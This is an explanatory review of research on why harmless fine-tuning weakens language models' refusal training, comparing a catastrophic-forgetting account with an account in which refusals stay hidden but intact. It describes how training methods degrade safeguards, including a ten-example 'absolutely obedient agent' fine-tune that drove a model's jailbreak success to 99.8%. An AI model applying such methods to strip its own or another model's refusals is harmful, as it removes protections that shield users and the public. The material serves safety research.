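# Catastrophic forgetting as an explanation for safety loss after benign fine-tuning

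## What refusal training is and how harmless fine-tuning weakens it

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware, while still answering ordinary ones. When somebody trains the finished model further on data with no harmful content, such as maths problems or everyday instructions, the model often begins to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This further training is called benign fine-tuning, and the people who do it usually only want a better maths tutor or a customer-service assistant.

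Researchers disagree about why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Some attribute it to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Others think that whatever refusal depends on is still inside the model but no longer controls its output, or that training on harmless answers itself teaches the model to comply.

### Where a model learns to refuse

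A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Pretraining sets these weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline them.

In instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, the developers then train the model on requests paired with good answers. The good answer to a harmful request is a refusal, so this stage trains the model to refuse. In preference training, which comes next, the developers supply a better and a worse answer to the same request and train the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure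 rewards the good ones. The model is then released to customers, who may fine-tune it again on their own data.

Most companies don't publish what goes into these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The instruction-tuning set for the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, has 2.15 million prompts, about 110,000 (5%) of them from safety datasets. Not all of these prompts are paired with refusals, since at least one of the datasets, WildJailbreak, also includes harmless requests with helpful answers. Safety prompts make up about 10% of the preference data (some 27,000 of 260,000). The team describes the data for the last stage, reinforcement learning, as a mixture of general chat, maths and code.

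Because the intermediate versions are public, outsiders can check when the refusals appear. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave each version of the 7-billion-parameter model the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and counted the answers that gave substantive harmful help. The base model's rate was 39.0%, which makes it look safer than it is, because rambling replies with no useful content count as safe. The rate fell to 8.9% after a round of instruction tuning that Olmo 3 Instruct shares with the reasoning version, and to 3.0% after a further round specific to Instruct. This model therefore learned nearly all of its refusal behavior during instruction tuning.

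The later stages undid a little of it. Preference training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it back down only to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the increase was larger, from 4.8% after instruction tuning to 9.8% at the end. The developers' own safety score for the same model, on which higher is better, fell from 89.5 to 87.6. This drift supports only weak conclusions, since each stage changed both the data and the training objective. Still, it is fairly clear that the model learned refusals late in training, from a small share of the examples, after trillions of tokens of other material.

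### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as instruction tuning, only with somebody else's data. Given requests $u_i$ and target answers $a_i$, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid u_i),$$

which amounts to making each target answer more probable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines a benign dataset as one with no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. For such a dataset, no term in the sum rewards the model for keeping its refusals or penalises it for losing them. Whatever happens to them is a side effect.

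Every experiment involves a few common settings. Batch size is the number of examples used for each adjustment of the weights. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each adjustment. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, so 12,800 examples at a batch size of 128 give 100 adjustments per epoch. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

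### Counting refusals

The usual measure of safety in this research is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful test requests that the model answers}}{\text{all harmful test requests}}$$

A higher attack success rate (ASR) means a less safe model. The name comes from work on deliberate attacks and is still used for benign fine-tuning, although there is no attacker.

Researchers test each version of a model on hundreds of prompts, so they use a second language model, called the judge, to decide which replies count as answers. For example, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and used a 13-billion-parameter classifier built for that collection to label each reply as harmful or safe.

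A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on ASR alone. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. They measure it on requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. To measure over-refusal, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a different judge, WildGuard, which labels a reply as refusal or compliance. The over-refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Before any further training, Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of the harmless prompts in one collection, XSTest, and 72.4% of those in the hard part of another, OR-Bench.

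The measured ASR also depends on the judge, and Latif and colleagues warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. An ASR of 16% in one paper and 33% in another may differ only because the judges have different thresholds. It is safer to compare the same model before and after training, using the same prompts and the same judge.

### The experiment of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, and most later work starts from their result. They studied Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, using the policy, the instruction and a scoring guide. The harmfulness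 rate is the share of replies that scored 5, which is stricter than most versions of ASR because it excludes replies that scored 4.

They then fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images, after connecting the model to an image encoder. For Llama they followed Meta's official recipe, updating all the weights with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128.

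| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Llama gave 1 fully harmful reply out of 330 before fine-tuning and 53 out of 330 after a single pass through Alpaca. The starting values differ slightly from row to row because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qi and colleagues kept that prompt the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the rise.

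Benign fine-tuning removed only part of the models' protection, whereas fine-tuning on a hundred openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8%. In both models and on every benign dataset, protection weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggested that the developers' safety data might have covered those categories less well, or that the imbalance might come from the pretraining text. The size of the loss varied with the learning rate and batch size, and adding refusal examples to the Alpaca data reduced it but did not eliminate it.

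Both models are now outdated. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo used in the experiment. The company is also winding down its fine-tuning service, which it closed to new organisations in May 2026 and which will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Anybody can still fine-tune a model with public weights, and the effect still occurs in these models. In the 2026 experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, fine-tuning on three harmless tasks in a row raised the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B.

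Qi and colleagues named two possible causes of this safety loss. One was catastrophic forgetting of the model's safety training. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training on purely helpful data makes a model less cautious. Their benign experiments could not distinguish between the two, because an epoch of Alpaca gives the model no practice at refusing and also thousands of consecutive examples of doing what the user asks. Either forgetting or learning to comply would produce the numbers in the table.

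### Forgetting, and the tools for studying it

Catastrophic forgetting is a much older problem than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a 1, until it had them all right, and then trained it on the sums that involve a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget more gradually. In a well-known 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then gradually lost those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

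The network forgets because it uses the same set of weights for everything it knows. French describes learning as movement through the space of all possible weights. Training on the twos moves the network from a point that suits the ones to a point that suits the twos but may not suit the ones. Researchers use "interference" to mean the effect that adjusting the weights for one task has on performance at another.

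The term catastrophic forgetting now covers any large loss on an earlier task caused by training on a later one, even if the loss is not total. Llama's loss was mild compared with the loss on the addition sums, since after Alpaca it still gave no fully harmful reply to 84% of the test. A result from a tiny network also may not carry over to a language model. French's review mentions work from 1993 in which the problem disappeared once a network had pretrained on random samples from a domain with regular structure, and language models are pretrained extensively. However, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as still almost entirely lacking the human ability to add new skills without damaging old ones.

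The simplest remedy is replay, or rehearsal, which mixes examples of the earlier task into the later training. For example, some of the ones stay in the practice set while the network learns the twos. According to French, every variant researchers had tried by 1999 made forgetting less severe. To preserve refusals, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each new task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

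Logit distillation here instead trains a model to reproduce the logits of an earlier version of itself on chosen prompts. Logits are the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next token. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, for instance, penalised the squared difference between the fine-tuned model's logits and the original model's logits on those same 500 examples. Anthony Robins used a cruder form of the idea in 1995, when he tried to protect networks whose old training data no longer existed. He fed such a network random inputs, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs into the new training data.

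What remains after forgetting can be measured by savings, the reduction in training needed to relearn something compared with learning it the first time. A network that took 100 rounds to learn a task and only 20 to relearn it has savings of 80%. The measure goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory in 1885. When Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to neural networks in 1989, they found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases of more complete forgetting. He reports a possible parallel in rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. They went back to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8, as if the original learning had left no trace. ASR measures only a model's outputs, so the same increase could occur whether refusals are gone or could be restored with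 a few training steps.

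## The case that refusals are forgotten like any other skill

On the forgetting account, a network loses its refusals because later training doesn't rehearse them, just as the network in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment lost its sums with a 1. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) frames this as a problem in continual learning, the field that studies how to train one model on a sequence of tasks. Safety training is task 1 and the customer's data are task 2. Ordinary fine-tuning optimises only for task 2, whereas good fine-tuning would also keep the loss on task 1 about where safety training left it.

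Alssum and colleagues apply this explanation in full only to benign data. If the customer's file also contains harmful examples, the model learns something that contradicts its safety training, and they see threats other than forgetting.

In a stronger version of the account, a network forgets everything through the same process, which damages its ability to refuse in the same way as its knowledge of a French verb or a fact about chemistry. This is a claim about mechanism, so whether it is true depends on what an individual update does.

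### What one training step does to refusals

Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the loss on the new data, and let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss on a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. A low $L_{\text{safe}}$ means that the model gives those refusals a high probability. The gradient of a loss, written $g$, lists the slope of that loss with respect to every weight. One step of fine-tuning at learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_{\text{task}}$, and a Taylor expansion gives the effect on the safety loss:

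$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,(g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{task}}$$

The first term depends on the dot product of the two gradients. A step that improves performance on the new task also makes refusals more likely if the dot product is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The second term depends on $H_{\text{safe}}$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the safety loss curves in each direction. Near a minimum of the safety loss, this term can't be negative, so it can't lower the loss. It doesn't depend on $g_{\text{safe}}$, so a step can weaken refusals even when the two gradients are orthogonal.

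A toy model with three weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows how. Suppose its safety loss is $50a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$ and it starts at $a = 0$, $b = 0.2$, $c = 0$, where the safety loss is 0.02 and its gradient is $(0, 0.2, 0)$. The model then takes one step with $\eta = 0.1$ on a task whose gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$. The dot product of the two gradients is zero, so the first term vanishes. But the curvature along $a$ is 100, so the second term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.5$, and the safety loss rises from 0.02 to 0.52. A task with the gradient $(0, 0, 1)$ would have left it at 0.02, because the safety loss doesn't depend on $c$. The cosine between the gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish the damaging task from the harmless one.

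Smaller steps don't remove the damage, and gradients that start out orthogonal can come to oppose each other during training. With $\eta = 0.01$, the first step moves $a$ to −0.01 and adds only 0.005 to the safety loss. But at the new position the slope of the safety loss along $a$ is −1, which opposes the task gradient of +1. Ten such steps reach the same point as the single large one, with the same loss of 0.52, and the two gradients oppose each other in nine of them.

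### The missing conflict

The best-known measurement of gradient conflict, in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), found almost none on harmless data. The paper proposes SafeGrad, a protective method that removes any component of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient before updating the weights. A-GEM, an older continual learning method, uses the same projection, and *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) groups the two together as "gradient surgery". The shared remedy suggests that safety loss and forgetting have a common cause, but it doesn't establish this, since the projection also protects a model against openly harmful examples.

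To find out when conflict arises, Yi and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in the user's data and computed the cosine between the two gradients. It was −0.16 when all the data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. They concluded that benign fine-tuning and safety do not conflict. Their default set-up is small, with Gemma-3-4B trained using LoRA on 1,000 examples of SST2, where the task is to label the sentiment of a sentence.

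Taken at face value, this is a serious objection. The cosine is positive, so to first order the benign task helped refusals very slightly. The value is also not quite what chance would give, since two random directions among a million trainable weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.001. However, the paper's main comparison of defences starts at 5% harmful data, so it doesn't show how much safety, if any, the model lost in the benign case.

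In contrast, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, later fine-tuned a Llama model on the same SST2 task and found a negative dot product in a large fraction of steps. However, their safety loss is unusual. Besides ordinary refusals, it requires the model to refuse while the neurons most associated with safety are switched off, and to produce similar outputs with and without those neurons. A task gradient could easily conflict with these added requirements without weakening a normal model's refusals.

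An average can also hide conflict in a minority of the data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a method for finding benign-looking examples whose gradients align with unsafe answers. Removing the most suspect 20% of Tulu 3, a large instruction dataset, lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22%. Suppose that nine tenths of a dataset have a cosine of +0.05 with the safety gradient and one tenth has −0.25. The average is then 0.02, as in the SafeGrad measurement. If all the gradients were the same length, this wouldn't cause any damage to first order, because the good examples would outweigh the bad. But a cosine doesn't measure length, and if the gradients of the bad tenth are three times as long, the dataset as a whole erodes refusals.

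*When Safety Routing Breaks* compared benign subsets chosen for high gradient conflict, for low gradient conflict and at random, and all three broke safety to a comparable degree. A hidden minority of high-conflict examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. Initial conflict seems sufficient for damage but not necessary, so a defender of the forgetting account must rely on the second term of the expansion or on conflict that develops during training.

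This weakens the case less than it seems to, because ordinary forgetting looks much the same. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then another, in one case moving from image classification to judging the sentiment of text. The first-order term captured little of the early rise in the old task's loss and sometimes predicted an improvement, while the second-order term captured the rise well. Measured by squared length, nearly 10% of the new task's update lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions for the old task, compared with about 0.06% for a random update.

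Peng and colleagues attribute this to training on the old task, which leaves the weight matrices dominated by a few directions. The directions to which the old task is sensitive and the new task's gradients both pass through those matrices, so they end up in the same small subspace. The networks they studied were far smaller than language models, and their derivation covers only deep linear networks. Still, a near-zero cosine is not evidence against forgetting if well-established cases of forgetting also have one.

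### How curvature could bend training towards refusals

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, developed this reply into a theory of safety loss. They grant that the gradient of a harmless task may start out orthogonal to everything refusals depend on, as one would expect in a model with billions of weights and only a few sensitive directions. But they argue that the path of training then curves into those directions.

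The theory measures sensitivity with the Fisher matrix $F$, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. For a model that already refuses ideally, it equals the curvature of the safety loss. The theory then requires three conditions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a small number of directions carries nearly all of the curvature, and each of them has a curvature of at least $\lambda$.
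2. Initial orthogonality: the task gradient $g$ has almost no component in those directions. If $P$ is the projection onto them, then $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the task gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Formally, $\|F^{1/2} P\, (\nabla g)\, g\| \ge \gamma$, where $\nabla g$ is the curvature of the task loss.

The curvature of the task loss bends the fine-tuning path, and how much this bend harms safety depends on the curvature of the safety loss.

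The proof treats training as a smooth path, with time $t$ roughly equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Expanding the path around its starting point $\theta^*$ gives

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

In the sensitive directions, initial orthogonality makes the first term negligible. Curvature coupling makes the second at least $\gamma t^2/2$, once each direction is weighted by its sensitivity. The safety loss is half the square of this displacement, or $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. This is the fourth-power law: doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. (The formal statement has an additional factor of $\lambda$, but the proof doesn't produce one, because $\gamma$ already includes the curvature.)

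The toy model can reproduce the law if the safety loss and starting point stay the same and the task loss is $c + ac$. The task gradient at the start is $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction that looked perfectly safe before. As training lowers $c$ to about $-t$, the task loss acquires a slope along $a$, and $a$ drifts to about $t^2/2$. This drift adds $50a^2 \approx 12.5t^4$ to the safety loss. The increase is 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$, 0.02 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.32 at $t = 0.4$, so refusals seem almost unchanged for a while and then give way quickly.

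Real training meets these assumptions only approximately. The simplest version of the proof starts from a model that is exactly optimal at refusing, although Springer and colleagues show that a weaker local condition is enough. It also assumes infinitely small steps and no randomness from batches. The time $t$ must be long enough for the $t^2$ drift to exceed any small initial overlap, but short enough for the expansion to hold.

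The proof approximates the safety loss by a quadratic, with an error that can grow as the cube of the distance travelled. Since that distance grows in proportion to $t$, the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The fourth-power law therefore follows only if the cubic error is negligible. The error is zero in the toy model because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic, but nobody has shown that it is small for a language model. The argument shows that curvature can undo initial orthogonality, but the fourth-power law is best read as describing an idealised case.

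The paper's experiments don't test that part. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix in the models they examined. They then computed how much the updates from seven datasets overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning of two small models, more overlap generally went with more harmful answers, though one Alpaca subset chosen for its damaging gradients was an exception. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. They didn't measure curvature coupling, which would have taken too much computation, or track how the damage changed over time. Fine-tuning also didn't always cause damage. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B went from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on either maths problems or dialogue summaries.

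Evidence on timing from another study only partly fits the theory. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved along a "danger" direction, obtained by training the model on harmful answers. The model's safety score fell slowly from 5 to 4 and then collapsed below 1, as one would expect from a steep power law. But movement along the danger direction was fastest early on and slowed before the collapse, whereas the theory predicts that drift into the sensitive directions accelerates. This mismatch is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the danger direction and the sensitive subspace aren't the same thing.

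Training also changes the sensitivity of refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that safety training lowered the sharpest curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the sharpness in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a set of science questions. This suggests that the refusal mechanism had become fragile again, but some of the increase could be a symptom of lost refusals. The measure uses the slopes of the refusals' log-probabilities, which shrink when a model is nearly certain to refuse and grow when it is not.

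### Shared directions and shared neurons

If refusals are an ordinary skill, they should share weight directions with other skills. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for a set of weight directions that serves only safety. They took the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, and kept only the part of a later update that lay in them. Compared with a random projection, this preserved more of the maths gain from an update learned from maths problems, and more of the harmfulness from an update learned from harmful answers. Removing those directions from an update learned from both kinds of data reduced harmfulness, but also made the models worse at maths.

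The directions that matter for safety thus seem to matter for learning in general. This agrees with the forgetting account, and it is compatible with a small sensitive subspace if other abilities depend on that subspace too. But in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning that ruined refusals reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. If both abilities rely on shared mechanisms, the forgetting account must also explain why refusals suffer so much more. The usual explanation is that benign data keep exercising general abilities but give the model no practice at refusing.

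In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap among neurons, the individual units inside a network. They fine-tuned eight open models on maths problems and tested them on harmful requests, counting a reply as misaligned if GPT-4.1 scored it 3 or more on a five-point harmfulness scale. Training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions, raised the misalignment rate by about 5 percentage points on average. Two other maths datasets each raised it by about 1 point.

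Researchers located the neurons behind refusal by pairing each harmful request with a slightly reworded version that models were sure to reject, then selecting the neurons whose activity rose most with the rewording. Switching these neurons off raised the misalignment rate by 13.26 points on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Maths accuracy fell by 18.19 points without the refusal neurons and by 7.32 without the random ones. This is direct evidence that refusal and maths share neurons, but random neurons make a lenient comparison, since a method that selects for large changes in activity may pick out neurons important for almost everything.

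Yan and colleagues then asked whether the sharing predicts the damage. For each stage of fine-tuning they measured how much the refusal neurons' activity had shrunk on harmful requests, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, and how much it had grown on maths, $\delta_{\text{math}}$. They combined the two into a score they call reciprocal activation shift:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

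The score is high only if both changes are large. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, its correlation with the rise in misalignment was 0.89. The correlation averaged 0.65 over four models, with a low of 0.30, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. Successive checkpoints of one training run aren't independent, and two quantities that drift steadily will correlate whatever the cause. The comparison with random neurons is therefore more informative than the correlation alone.

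Another result in the same paper fits poorly with the forgetting account. Training the models to copy text from the maths questions changed misalignment by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for training on real solutions to the same questions. This may be because copying is so easy that it hardly changes the weights, but that explanation works less well for a second comparison, between worked solutions of similar length that differed in style. Training on solutions that used mental shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation for a first guess, raised misalignment in all eight models, while training on solutions edited to remove those habits lowered it in five of them.

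### Five predictions

The forgetting account explains safety loss, rather than just naming it, only if it makes predictions about refusals that could prove false. It makes five such predictions, some riskier than others.

1. Damage should grow with the size of the update, whatever the data are about. Peng and colleagues express forgetting as roughly half the product of the squared distance travelled, the sharpness of the old task's loss, and the degree to which the update aligns with the sharp directions. Two harmless datasets that move the weights equally far should therefore do similar damage, unless their alignment differs. The more that alignment turns out to depend on what the answers teach, the less "whatever the data are about" is true.

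2. Replay should prevent the loss. It puts the safety gradient back into every update, so the model can correct the drift before it accumulates. Alssum and colleagues did get lower attack success rates from continual-learning methods than from plain fine-tuning. If replay works by preserving an old skill, it should also protect kinds of refusal that are absent from the replayed examples.

3. Relearning should show savings. Fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance from a point where the model refused well, so the way back should take fewer examples than the original safety training did. Fast recovery is also what one would expect if refusals were merely hidden, which makes the amount of savings more telling than its existence.

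4. Whatever the model learned last and no longer practises should go first. Nothing in the derivation mentions dates, so this prediction needs the further assumption that late training leaves a skill in a more exposed position. Other late and unpractised habits, such as a required answer format, should then fade alongside refusals, and refusals taught earlier should last longer.

5. A larger model should hold on to its refusals better to the extent that it holds on to other old skills better. If scale protected facts and languages but did nothing for refusals, they would not be forgotten like any other skill.

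## The case that refusals are hidden rather than erased

The loss-of-access account holds that whatever refusal depends on survives benign fine-tuning but no longer controls the output. The model would still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but start its reply to both with "Sure". Much of the support comes from experiments on facts, because researchers can check whether a network still contains a particular fact, whereas it's harder to say what it would mean for a network to still contain a refusal.

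### Losing the task but keeping the facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found it implausible that a little new training could wipe out what a model had learned from more than 100,000 safety examples. They proposed that

$$\text{task performance} = \text{task alignment} + \text{underlying knowledge},$$

where task alignment is the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. The plus sign is loose, since a model with all the knowledge and no alignment would still score close to zero. They call a drop in performance spurious forgetting if the model has lost alignment but kept the knowledge.

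To separate the two, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about people already covered in its training. This question-answering stage, Task 0, taught the model how to retrieve facts but added no new ones. Task 1 used the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people.

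Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 training steps. The team then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of Task 1 still scored 96%. The two halves shared no facts, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the test answers, and they must still have been in its weights.

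Zheng and colleagues use this test as a definition, calling forgetting of task A spurious if training on another dataset that shares no knowledge with A restores performance on A to its old level. Such a dataset is easy to construct for facts, because a model can't learn one invented person's birthday from another's. It is much harder to construct for refusals, because every refusal teaches roughly the same lesson. Training on a few refusals of other requests might therefore teach the behavior again rather than uncover it.

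The paper does test refusals, but not after ordinary benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an "absolutely obedient agent" reduced its safety score from 100% to zero, and brief training on ten refusals restored nearly all of it. The first ten examples contain no harmful requests, but unlike a set of maths problems, they teach obedience directly.

Zheng and colleagues traced the damage to the bottom layers of the network, those nearest the input. Freezing these layers during Task 1 kept accuracy on Task 0 at up to 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary training and 77% for replaying a fifth of the old data. In the obedience test, freezing the bottom six layers lowered the jailbreak success rate from 99.8% to 1.2%. However, freezing leaves fewer weights for learning the obedient persona, so this result doesn't prove that the damage normally starts in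 those layers.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out what could hide a fact without erasing it. They also used invented people, but split the possible answers to each question into two halves. People in set A had answers from the first half, and people in set B from the second. After a model had learned both sets, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

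Recall of set A collapsed within a few dozen steps, while the model still got most of the new facts wrong. Recall then recovered, although the training data contained no facts from set A, and later went into a slow, lasting decline. In a Transformer with the usual components of a language model, recall fell to 53% at step 30, climbed back to 93% and eventually fell to 75%. When the new answers came from both halves, only the slow decline occurred.

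A simplified network reproduces all three phases. It represents each question as a vector called a key:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all questions, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ measures how much the keys share. A first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. The network then normalises this state (rescales it to a fixed length), and a second layer turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

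**The shared shift.** Learning a new fact changes $W_1$, and this moves the hidden state of every fact with a similar key. The hidden state of an old fact $a$ moves at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $n$ is the number of new facts, $\delta_b$ is the error on new fact $b$ (the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state), and $\bar\delta$ is the average of these errors. In words, every old hidden state moves against the average error on the new facts, at a speed proportional to how much the keys share. The approximation works because the fact-specific parts of two keys are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space, which leaves an overlap of about $\alpha$. Since $-\alpha\bar\delta$ is the same for every old fact, they all move together.

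The average error is large at first because the model spreads its predictions about the new people over both halves of the answers, while the correct answers are all in the second half. Every correction therefore includes a push towards the second half. Suppose that, for somebody in set A, the model gives Boston a score of 6, Chicago 4 and Denver 3, and only Denver is in the second half. Adding 5 to every answer in that half makes Denver the winner with 8, but Boston still beats Chicago, so the model has kept what it learned about this person. In an attention-only Transformer, recall of set A fell as low as 12%, but the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of the facts.

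**Recovery.** Normalisation is what later reverses the shift. Because the hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. This helps at first, since the specific parts for the new people point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift gets in the way, and further training shrinks it. If $s$ is the length of the shift and $\sigma$ the length of the specific part, then

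$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. The margin $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the specific parts. Early in training $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, so the shift grows. Later $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is close to zero and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is positive, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation the $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ term disappears, and the old facts stay hidden.

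**Erosion** is the part of the loss that is overwriting in the ordinary sense. The specific parts of the keys aren't perfectly orthogonal, so each new fact also shifts each old one slightly, in its own way. Nothing reverses these shifts, so they accumulate. When the simplified network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as the answer for a random new key.

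Palit and colleagues also tested the mechanism in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, using facts it had already learned. The model recalled 87% of these facts before the new training. They then trained it either on invented people with random attributes or on real products and their manufacturers. At several points they removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, since the shared shift should be concentrated there.

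| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | After removing the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Removing the strongest direction also made the model forget some of the new facts, but the effect differed from stopping training earlier, because at equal accuracy on the new products, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one.

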